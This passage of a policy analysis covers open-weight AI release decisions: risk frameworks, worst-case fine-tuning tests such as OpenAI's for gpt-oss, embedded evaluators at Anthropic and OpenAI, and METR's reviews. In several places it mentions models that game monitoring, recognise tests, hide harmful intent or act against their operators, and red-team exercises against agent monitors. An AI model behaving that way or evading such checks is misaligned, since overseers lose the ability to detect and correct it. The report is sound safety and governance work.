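| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm? | Attackers of every kind get access at once, and other people's changes may introduce new faults |
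| Enabling capability | What could the model help someone do? | The developer has to count the most that a skilled team could get out of it by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well can society prevent harm and recover from it? | Defenders get the model too, but attackers may adapt faster |

A model crosses the threshold when environment, threats and capability together create more risk than society can absorb, so Tse and colleagues want lower triggers for open models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safeguards around a hosted model stop 90% of harmful requests. Once the developer publishes the weights, attackers can get all of those requests answered. An open model could then do as much harm as the hosted one even if it were only a tenth as useful to each attacker. A capability score that is acceptable in a hosted model may therefore be too high in an open one.

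Resilience is the hardest dimension to apply. Tse and colleagues write that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on the society that receives it. A country whose laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA may be able to withstand a release that its neighbour can't, but a developer can't publish a model in one country without publishing it in the other. If a pandemic could start anywhere, it seems safest to set the threshold by the least prepared country, which would rule out many more releases.

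Tse and colleagues ask developers for a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions and give no numbers. Numbers would be hard to justify at present, and a score that is alarming in biology may mean little in hacking. But without numbers, a company that wants to publish can nearly always claim to have made a holistic judgment.

The third stage, analysis, starts before training, when the developer estimates how much more dangerous the model will be without its safeguards than with them. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger, so the decision to train a bigger model is partly a decision about risk. Before release, the developer should attack its own model by fine-tuning it and by altering it in other ways, such as merging it with another model or editing its weights directly. It should repeat the affected tests whenever the training, the tools or the form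 of release changes materially. After release, it has only indirect evidence, such as abuse of similar hosted models and altered versions on public sites.

How much testing an open model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simple checks. This saves effort, but a model well below the best closed models can still be dangerous if those models are capable enough.

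In the fourth stage, evaluation, the developer puts the model into one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and a way for people to report problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, to vetted users or through a hosted service |
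| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A hosted model in this zone can launch with account checks and filters, but a published one can't rely on them, so developers should normally release a yellow-rated model through a channel other than public download, at least for a while. Tse and colleagues also say that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open models, and that developers should report this uncertainty. They use GLM-5.3 to illustrate the choice of channel, but they don't say which zone it was in or what test result would have stopped Z.ai from publishing it.

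To reduce risk, Tse and colleagues rely most on filtering the training data, but they also want other safeguards because filtering can fail. They recommend publishing separate filters with the weights because honest businesses can build on these filters, even though anyone can switch them off. They also recommend that hosting platforms take over the identity checks that the developer can no longer make.

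The last stage, governance, is meant to ensure that people carry out the earlier ones. The developer should have a committee to review releases and a plan for emergencies, and the companies that host or adapt the model need similar arrangements. If a model reasons at length before it answers, its documentation should also disclose whether the safety monitoring covers all of that reasoning or only the final answer.

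### Does openness add to the risk of losing control?

Tse and colleagues leave out of their list of added risks the large danger of loss of control, in which an AI acts against the wishes of the people running it and they can't stop it. The researchers found no substantial evidence that open release makes this danger worse than closed release does, and say they will add it if such evidence appears.

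There are good reasons for their position. The most capable models are closed, and they are presumably the most likely to escape control. An unreleased OpenAI model reportedly broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so secrecy doesn't prevent such failures. Open weights also let more researchers look for signs of deception inside a model.

These points are mostly about how likely a model is to start acting against people's wishes. Openness matters more for what happens once it does. A developer can switch off a hosted model that behaves dangerously but can't recall an open one, and some users may have given their copies unmonitored access to their files, money or computers.

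Much of the framework supports this objection. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in one open model, such as the ability to game monitoring, can spread to many products. They note that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes a clean result before release less reassuring. They also discuss models that form a harmful intention while their answers look harmless. All of these problems are harder to deal with when nobody can withdraw the model.

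The lack of evidence is also a weak reason to leave the risk out, because open models that can work alone for long periods are recent. The general framework's red lines do include loss of control, so a developer that follows both documents would still suspend a model that crossed one. But there is no clear instruction to set the trigger lower for open models. Tse and colleagues recommend a lower trigger for misuse because more people can alter an open model, in more settings, and nobody can recall it. The same argument applies equally well to loss of control.

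### Tiers of access and types of attacker

"Beyond the Binary", the 2025 proposal by Özcan and colleagues, also matches the form of release to the risk, but puts more of the burden of proof on the developer. Under this proposal, a company should release a model openly only when it has credible evidence that it can manage the risks, so missing evidence counts against release. Under the three-zone scheme, by contrast, a developer with unclear results could defend placing a model in either the green or the yellow zone.

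The two proposals also differ on the most dangerous models. A red rating suspends a release until the developer evaluates the model again. Özcan and colleagues consider the possibility that some models will never have a safe tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They advise developers who care about openness to put more work into helping people use existing open models, instead of always publishing stronger ones.

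Like Tse and colleagues, they don't say what score should move a model from one tier to the next. They would leave this to government institutes and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They recommend that developers argue for a release with a safety case, a document that sets out precise claims about a model's safety, the evidence for each claim, and how the evidence supports it. This would at least let critics find any faulty step in the argument.

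Any such case depends on who the attacker is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers and found that they describe attackers very differently. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others mentioned only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia didn't specify an attacker. If two companies test for different attackers, their results aren't comparable, even when both say they measured the risk of a cyberattack.

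Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes:

- technical skill with AI, from typing prompts to making breakthroughs
- prior knowledge of the field, such as biology or hacking
- organisation, from one person to an institution of a hundred or more
- infrastructure, such as laboratories and computers
- money, from under $1,000 to over $10 million
- time, from less than a day to more than six months

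Infrastructure has four levels and each of the five others has five, which allows 12,500 attacker profiles (5⁵ × 4), more than anyone would test. The profiles are meant to make a developer state its assumptions before testing, so that it can't choose a convenient attacker afterwards.

One of Zhang's two examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, with little money but several months to spare. This person already has the knowledge, so the useful test is whether the model helps an expert plan. The other is a group of five criminals who have money and technical skill but know little about their target and want to be paid within a week. For the group, the tests should measure whether the model fills gaps in their knowledge. A policy that called both "moderately capable" would obscure this difference.

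The examples also show how easily people can misapply the scheme. The researcher supposedly has little experience beyond ordinary chatbots, yet Zhang rates their technical skill at the second level, which means running one's own model. The difference matters a great deal for open weights, because a person at the first level couldn't use them without help. The criminals rent their infrastructure but get a rating that requires owning it.

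Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker, from ordinary users to groups with resources like a developer's. Assessing each kind separately can also understate the risk of an open model, because an unskilled attacker can use a version that an expert has already altered. A developer should therefore plan for an attacker with the abilities of the best-equipped person likely to alter the model and the intentions of the most malicious person likely to download the altered version.

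### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI did something close to this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. It made versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that were as dangerous as it could make them in biology and hacking, and kept them private. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level OpenAI calls "High", and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. A model at the High level in biology gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

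OpenAI concluded that the answer to both questions was no. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, give the results:

- The altered model refused almost nothing.
- It did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests, and was one point ahead on that one. OpenAI had rated o3 below High.
- On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's open model R1 with web access.
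- It was generally the best open model in biology, but clearly ahead of all its open rivals on only one of OpenAI's four tests.

The comparison with other open models was not quite fair, because OpenAI had not made those models more dangerous in the same way. If it had, they would have scored higher. The comparison therefore overstates how much danger the release adds, which is an error on the side of caution for a developer deciding whether to release. It also means that the open models already available were more dangerous than their scores suggest.

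OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method rather than repeat the work, which needed a lot of computing power. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI then corrected a biology test that had overstated performance and reran all the models on it. It also trained the altered model on material closer to that test and described the attacker it had in mind. It showed how much of the change in scores came from removing refusals, and published a check on whether more computing time when the model is used would raise the scores. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's tally comes to eight.

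The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for "High", which OpenAI did only in part. It explained why it had included one of the tests, but said the rating came from a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore check that the altered model scored below o3, but not that o3 was safe enough to serve as a standard.

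OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. METR notes that the reviewers' mandate did not cover anyone richer, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for honest reasons and publishes the result, which other people could then misuse. METR also wasn't asked whether OpenAI should release the model.

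The method is still a good precedent and much better than testing refusals, but the results are out of date because the open models of 2026 are far more capable than those OpenAI used for comparison.

### Moonshot's frontier rule

Moonshot has a much simpler standard. The Indian Express reported that it aims not to publish weights that extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability. This is not a promise, and it covers only hacking.

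If "absolute frontier" means the best model anywhere, the developer may publish a new model if it scores no higher than the best score any model has reached. A company that trails the leader may therefore publish every model it makes, so the rule restrains only a company that is about to take the lead.

The rule would have allowed Moonshot to release a much better hacking model than Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. In British and American government tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3 completed about 11 fewer steps of a simulated attack, on average, than the best American models.

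More importantly, other companies can raise the limit by building stronger models, even if they keep them private. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 on a hacking test. Its developer then trains one that scores 80, decides it is too dangerous for the public, and offers it only to a few vetted defenders. Nobody outside that group is safer, yet every open developer that follows Moonshot's rule may now publish a model that scores 80. Open models trail closed ones in hacking by only a few months, so these developers may soon release models that score above 50.

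A supporter of the rule could reply that the vetted defenders will use those months to repair their software, which makes a similar open model less dangerous when it arrives. This may well be true of large companies. But if the release is acceptable because of these repairs, the limit should depend on how many organisations have made them, which the leader's score doesn't measure.

It is also unclear what counts as the frontier. According to figures from Z.ai in The Standard, GLM-5.3 did slightly better than Mythos 5 on a test of finding software flaws, but scored only 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.3 therefore extended the frontier on the first test but was far behind it on the second. A developer that can choose the test afterwards could justify almost any release. Closed developers also have models they haven't announced, so an outsider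 can't know the true value of *F*.

A fixed limit would avoid these problems because other developers' models could not change it. But like a fixed baseline for marginal risk, it could forbid a release that adds almost no danger. Developers therefore probably need both a fixed limit and a comparison with what people can already download.

### One release decision, step by step

Suppose two companies, Aster and Birch, have each trained a model, and the two models have identical test results. All figures in this example are invented.

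| Test (score out of 100) | With safeguards | Without safeguards, after further training by the testers | Best open rival, altered in the same way | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 12 | 58 | 54 | 80 |
| Biology | 9 | 41 | 40 | 62 |

Both companies ignore the scores measured with safeguards, because somebody will remove the safeguards. Moonshot's rule would let both publish, since 58 is well below 80. Under the three zones, the answer is unclear. Aster could call its model green because it is far behind the best closed model and only slightly better at hacking than an open one. But Tse and colleagues also tell developers to watch the total increase in risk over many releases, so Birch could call the same model yellow because a score of 58 would have been alarming two years earlier.

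Both developers give security companies hosted access for six weeks, and the companies' findings don't change the scores. Each developer then compares the harm and the benefit of publishing the weights.

They agree about hacking. Attackers who use open models cost their victims $200 million a month. If the damage rises in proportion to the score, the release adds 4/54 of that, or about $15 million a month. Both expect a rival to publish an equally capable model in five months, so they count only five months of extra damage, or about $74 million. Most customers can use a hosted version, but publishing the weights is worth another $25 million a month to people who can't, or $125 million over the five months. So far, the benefit of publishing exceeds the damage by about $51 million.

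Two developers, Aster and Birch, disagree about the biological risk of releasing model weights. The one-point difference on the biology test is almost no evidence, because the test's margin of error is five points. Both put the cost of a pandemic, including the deaths, at $10 trillion. Aster thinks there is one chance in a million that the release will lead to a pandemic that would not have happened otherwise. That adds an expected cost of $10 million, and Aster publishes the weights. Birch thinks the chance is one in 100,000, which makes the expected cost $100 million, and it doesn't release them.

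The two decisions would be equally good if the chance were about one in 200,000. No existing test can show whether the actual chance is higher or lower, so the companies have made different guesses about something nobody has measured, and neither has misread the evidence. Aster should at least ask other developers for their guesses before it publishes, because of the unilateralist's curse.

Birch can offer the model as a hosted service and let biosecurity researchers study the weights in a sandbox. It could also pay for a study of whether the model helps novices in a real laboratory, which would narrow the range of reasonable guesses far more than another written test. If the results are reassuring, Birch can then publish the weights. Aster could run the same study, but a bad result would come too late to change its decision.

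## What can safety institutes do for open developers, and how independent are they?

Aster and Birch, the two invented companies, tested their own models and guessed at the danger themselves. A safety institute could have repeated the tests, questioned the guesses, or told the public how each company reached its decision. Its usefulness would depend on what the companies let it see and whether they could stop it from publishing.

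### Six roles

An institute can work with a developer, or on its models, in at least six ways.

| Role | Access it needs | Power it has | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Plans, accounts and regular reports on the work | It can attach conditions to the money, or stop paying | Work that other sponsors pay for, and what strangers do with published code |
| Co-author of rules | Enough contact with staff to write rules they can follow | Persuasion, unless the developer commits itself to the rules | Whether anyone follows them |
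| Tester before release | The unreleased model and, if the weights will be public, permission to alter it | It can warn the developer while there is still time to act | How managers weigh its warning against their other aims |
| Embedded observer | Staff, internal documents and models still in training | It can report facts that outsiders would never learn, if its terms allow this | Whatever the company excludes |
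| Public grader | Published documents and answers to its questions | It can help or hurt a company's reputation | Tests and decisions that the company keeps to itself |
| Researcher on released weights | A copy of the weights and enough computing power | It can publish its findings without asking anyone | How the developer trained the model, and what it knew before the release |

In any of these roles, an institute can stop a release only if the developer has agreed to let it. When METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, for example, it had no say in whether the company published the weights.

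Safety institutes are most independent when they study released weights. SaferAI and CAISI didn't need Z.ai's consent to test GLM-5.2, and Z.ai couldn't have cut them off after a bad result. Someone who tests a closed model usually works through an account that the company can close. This research comes too late to affect the release, but it can help defenders, hosting platforms and whoever decides about the next model. It is also expensive for the largest models. Mozilla recommends 64 chips for Kimi K3, which a small non-profit may not have.

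Some of these roles conflict. An institute that has funded a project or helped write its rules has a reason to want the project to look good, so someone else should evaluate it.

### What Concordia AI and Z.ai have agreed

The partnership between Concordia AI and Z.ai is probably the closest current counterpart to SIAI's work with OpenCog, because Z.ai also aims to build AGI and publishes its models. SIAI paid for code, while Concordia AI helped write rules. Tse and colleagues list five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai. They also thank the participants in workshops in Paris and Shanghai, and six people who commented on the framework, including Stephen Casper, whose review of unsolved technical problems they cite repeatedly.

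Tse and colleagues don't say who paid for the work. Concordia AI describes itself as independent and may well have covered its own costs, but a reader can't tell whether any money passed between it and Z.ai. Payment from Z.ai wouldn't make the advice wrong, but knowing about it would help readers judge the framework's example of a well-staged release, which is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3. The only source they cite for this example is Z.ai's announcement on X. Gabriel Wagner, who told The Standard that he knew of no earlier Chinese lab that had publicly delayed weights for safety, works for Concordia AI and was one of the six commenters. He may well be right, but his statement isn't an independent check on how Z.ai handled the release.

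The framework does not oblige Z.ai to apply it. It makes recommendations to developers in general and includes no promise from Z.ai, no starting date and no named person responsible. Z.ai could skip all the recommended tests and publish its next model without breaking its word. This is normal for a public guide, but people who see a developer's name on a set of safety rules may well assume that the developer has adopted them.

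Still, writing rules with a developer has advantages. Outsiders working alone might recommend tests that no company could carry out, and engineers are probably more likely to use a procedure their colleagues helped design. Z.ai had no published safety framework before this, so even a voluntary one is progress.

GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026 and the framework cites documents from the middle of September, so only a later model can show whether the partnership has changed what Z.ai does. For its next major release, Z.ai would have to publish:

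- the zone in which it placed the model, and the results that would have put the model in a stricter one
- scores for versions that testers had deliberately made as dangerous as they could, beside scores for other open and closed models
- the name of an outside team that had full access to the weights before release, and what that team found
- anything that Z.ai changed because of the tests, such as a later date, a removed skill or a smaller release.

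The last item would be the most convincing. If a company follows its rules only when they permit what it already wanted to do, the rules haven't restrained it. One release that needed no changes wouldn't prove this, since the model might be safe, but a long series of such releases would be suspicious.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The most ambitious arrangements for outside scrutiny are at closed developers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The company said it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The evaluators are supposed to review the unpublished material on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

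According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that, apart from such exceptions, Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

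Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. The six evaluators have also signed binding agreements, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents METR's other experts from checking the team's evidence for mistakes.

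METR may publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can insist on redactions in narrow categories it set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms of these agreements with Anthropic's three tiers of access.

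| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | A narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |
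| OpenAI's four assessors | Within a scope agreed for each assessor | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Outside evidence on this subject is especially scarce, yet SecureBio has the weakest right to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding that right after this review.

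The evaluators had to bargain for these terms. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar statement days later. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. If the two people were right, the evaluators got considerably better terms than the companies first offered. An institute with less expertise or a smaller reputation might have had to accept the original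 terms.

### Do evaluators criticise the companies that let them in?

Five days after the announcement, METR published a critical review of Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's wishes. The reviewers thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They read a version with examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

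This is serious criticism, and nobody could have made the point about monitoring from public documents. But METR had agreed to do the review earlier, under worse terms, so the criticism didn't result from the new access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or block it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented.

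So an evaluator can be frank under poor terms if the company lets it. But when a company can veto reviews, the public sees only the ones it allows. If it blocked every very harsh review and allowed every moderately harsh one, its published record would look just like that of a company that tolerates criticism. Anthropic may well have been willing to publish a much harsher review than this one, but a single review can't show that.

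In November, METR had much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive internal data. The section covers AI that automates the research used to build better AI. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

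METR also estimated that Anthropic, whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down, was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the company supplied internal data for this analysis over about 11 weeks, and that METR also interviewed staff.

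Anthropic "redacted a lot" from this work, according to a post by co-founder Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would have revealed commercial secrets and shown other companies how to go faster. His second reason is a good one if faster progress is dangerous. Outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, although METR was free to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material.

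McCandlish added that the project was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before they arrived. Neither review therefore tests the terms that Anthropic announced in October. The reviews do suggest that greater access may help the evaluator more than it helps readers. In October, METR had little access and nothing was redacted, while in November it learned far more but couldn't report its detailed estimates.

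Some of METR's other work has had more concrete results. METR (2026) updated its review of an Anthropic risk report from February and said it expected the company to change the public text accordingly. METR's *Updates* also lists two exercises in which its staff spent three weeks attacking a company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. One was at Anthropic in March, and the other, with an employee of Redwood Research, was at OpenAI in October. Both found new vulnerabilities. A company can confirm and fix a specific weakness even if it disagrees with the evaluator about the overall level of risk.

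### What would suit an open developer?

An open developer shouldn't simply copy these agreements. Unlike Anthropic, it can't withdraw a model after launch, so the tester who examines the model before release matters most, and the timing of the tests matters more than how many months the tester can spend on site.

OpenAI's right to ask for a delay in publishing a report would work poorly for an open model. Suppose an institute finishes a report on 1 June that finds a model dangerous, the developer asks for 30 days to review it, and the weights go online on 10 June. People could then download the model for three weeks before they could read the report. For an open model, it would make more sense to let the institute ask for a delay to the release.

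The institute also needs full access to the weights, so that it can alter the model as an attacker would. This should be easier to arrange with an open developer than with a closed company. Anthropic hides its architecture from METR because a leak would help competitors, but an open developer will soon publish its architecture anyway.

Access to the training data is harder to get, since most open developers intend to keep it secret. But filtering this data is the most promising safeguard for open weights, and an institute can't tell how well a developer filtered the data without looking at what remained. The institute may not need a copy, since the developer could let it search the data on the developer's own machines and take away only its notes.

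An institute that holds a copy of a model's weights risks having it stolen. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. If thieves took an unreleased open model from an institute, they could publish it before anyone had decided whether to release it. An institute should probably test the most dangerous models on the developer's hardware, as METR's team does at Anthropic. But the developer can then watch the tests, so both sides should agree on what the developer may record.

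Once an open model is published, anyone can test it without permission. Its developer therefore gains little by suppressing a bad score, because SaferAI or a government laboratory may publish a similar one within weeks. Outsiders can also check an institute's findings. If METR wrongly reported that an unreleased Anthropic model was safe, hardly anyone outside the company could correct it, whereas many people could expose the same mistake about an open model. They still couldn't undo the release, and an attacker might find the mistake first.

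A model's weights don't reveal what the developer's managers knew, which warnings they rejected, or whether they had always planned to publish. An observer embedded with the developer could help answer these questions. The observer could arrive when the developer chooses its training data, attend the meetings where managers discuss the test results, and leave after the release. METR's team may stay at Anthropic all year, but this observer wouldn't need to.

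A badly written contract could leave an institute less free to publish its findings than a member of the public. Reuters saw a contract that could prevent evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Suppose an institute under such a contract finds before release that 20 training examples are enough to restore a dangerous skill. After release, a student could download the model, find the same thing and publish it, while the institute would still have to check whether its own result was confidential. The agreement should end any restriction on such findings when the developer releases the weights, except where publishing them would mainly help attackers.

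### Grades from outside

A developer that won't let anyone in can still face a public grader. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies about twice a year. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies, including five that publish or have published the weights of major models:

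| Developer | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. All five developers in the table failed the section on existential safety, which covers how a company would keep control of much more powerful AI, and no company scored above a D+ on it.

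The grades come from a panel of seven researchers and governance experts, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. They looked at evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, lets outsiders test its models before launch and protects whistleblowers. The evidence came from public documents and a survey. Of the five companies in the table, only Z.ai and Meta answered the survey. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the published grade is the average of the reviewers' grades.

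The index does not clearly show that companies that publish weights care less about safety. OpenAI and Google publish some open models too, Meta had already turned to a closed one by the time of the index, and xAI scored 0.65, below both Z.ai and Alibaba. The clearest criticism of the Chinese developers is that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published safety framework and no clear policy for whistleblowers. But the recommendations to all three are almost word for word the same, so they give Z.ai little help with its particular problems.

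The index also measures disclosure as much as safety. A company that tested its model carefully but told nobody would look much like one that never tested it. This is a fair way to treat companies that ask for the public's trust, but an F for risk assessment doesn't prove that a company did nothing. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing have less to do with safety practice. They cover whether the company responded to the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

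The index's method doesn't fit open weights very well either. One indicator covers the protection of safeguards from fine-tuning, but four of the nine indicators on current harms are safety benchmarks, and good results on these mean little once somebody has removed a model's refusals. None of the 37 indicators specifically covers how a company decides whether to publish weights. The index also leaves out Moonshot, which released the most capable open model of the summer.

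The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June, before Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai came out. In the next edition, Z.ai may cite that framework as the document it was missing. The reviewers should give Z.ai a little credit for helping to write the framework and much more if it can show that it complied.

### Money, friends and access

The companies choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back, so an evaluator has a reason to be lenient. Being paid by the company can make this worse. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, but it will pay for Accenture's evaluators, as Stanciuc's *Anthropic is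 funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out.

A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they evaluate or depend on them financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Accenture is in tension with this standard. Accenture is a large firm with many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic's money, but it makes its own money by helping businesses adopt AI and would gain little from frightening them.

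METR takes no payment for its work and is funded by donations. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Companies do give it model access and free usage, which it needs for its research. It therefore depends on companies mostly for access, which donors cannot replace if a company withdraws it.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where having lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as a conflict of interest.

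Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and Anthropic's promise not to veto reports answers part of the complaint. The October review also makes it hard to argue that METR's friendships stop it from criticising Anthropic. But Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't send its examiners home, and the regulator behind them can order it to change, whereas METR can only publish. That may be enough while both sides agree that the risk is low, but nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator concludes that a model worth billions of dollars is too dangerous to use.

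An open developer may be unable to afford an evaluator. A company that gives away its weights can't easily spend $1 billion on evaluators, and a small volunteer project can't spend anything. If developers, hosting companies and governments paid into a common fund, and someone other than the developer chose the evaluator, a small project could get a proper test from an evaluator that didn't need to please the developer.

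### Can an institute make things worse?

An institute's name may reassure people who never read the terms of its involvement. SIAI's support for OpenCog and Concordia AI's work with Z.ai could both have had this effect. An institute that stayed away would avoid lending its reputation to a risky project, but it would also learn less and have less chance of changing anything. An institute that takes part can reduce the danger by stating bluntly what it didn't do. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed the limits of their access and Anthropic's right of veto at the top of their review. Developers are unlikely to be as careful in their press releases, so the institute also needs the right to correct them in public.

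Help with safety can also speed up development. Tests show a developer where its model fails, and engineers may use them as targets. An institute that helps a company launch with confidence may also help it launch sooner. People can benefit when a safe model arrives early, but the added speed should worry anyone who thinks the race between developers is itself dangerous.

The effect of an institute's help depends greatly on the kind of help. SIAI paid for general-purpose AGI code, which was useful to anyone who wanted to build an AGI, careful or not. Measuring how much a fine-tuned model could help a bioterrorist does very little to improve the model as a product. An institute could therefore favour work that developers have little commercial reason to fund. Companies will often pay to make models more reliable anyway, because customers want reliability, but they usually have little commercial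 reason to check filtered training data for dangerous biology.

The case is harder when an institute's advice makes a release possible. Suppose a developer would have kept a model private, but an institute shows it how to remove enough hacking skill to bring the model under the developer's limit. The release may now be acceptable, or the limit may have been too high all along. The institute should give its own opinion of the limit as well as help the developer meet it, because an institute that isn't willing to criticise the limit is working as a consultant.

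### Terms for a sound agreement

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA. An open developer would have to go further, because it has only one chance to act on what the institute finds. A sound agreement would contain these terms:

- The institute receives the final weights and the training code, can search the training data, and may alter the model in any way that an attacker could.
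- The testing period begins when the final version arrives, and the affected tests start again if the developer changes the model materially.
- The two sides write down beforehand which results would make the developer delay, restrict or cancel the release.
- The institute chooses its own methods and can interview staff without a manager present.
- The developer can't veto the report. It can remove only details that would help attackers and secrets in categories fixed in advance, and the report says whether any conclusion rests on what it removed.
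- The weights stay private until the report is public, with a deadline so that a slow institute can't block the release indefinitely.
- Both sides disclose who pays and how much. If the developer pays, it does so in advance and whatever the findings, and nobody with close personal ties to its staff works on the report.
- Neither side can keep the end of the agreement secret, and the institute may explain publicly why it left.
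- After the release, the institute may test the model and publish the results as freely as any stranger.
- The developer may quote the report but can't describe the model as approved by the institute.

A developer with a rival close behind will probably find the release-date rule the hardest to accept. If the developer refuses, the institute could still test the model, but it should announce before starting that the model may be available to download before the results are published.

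## What do governments require of open release?

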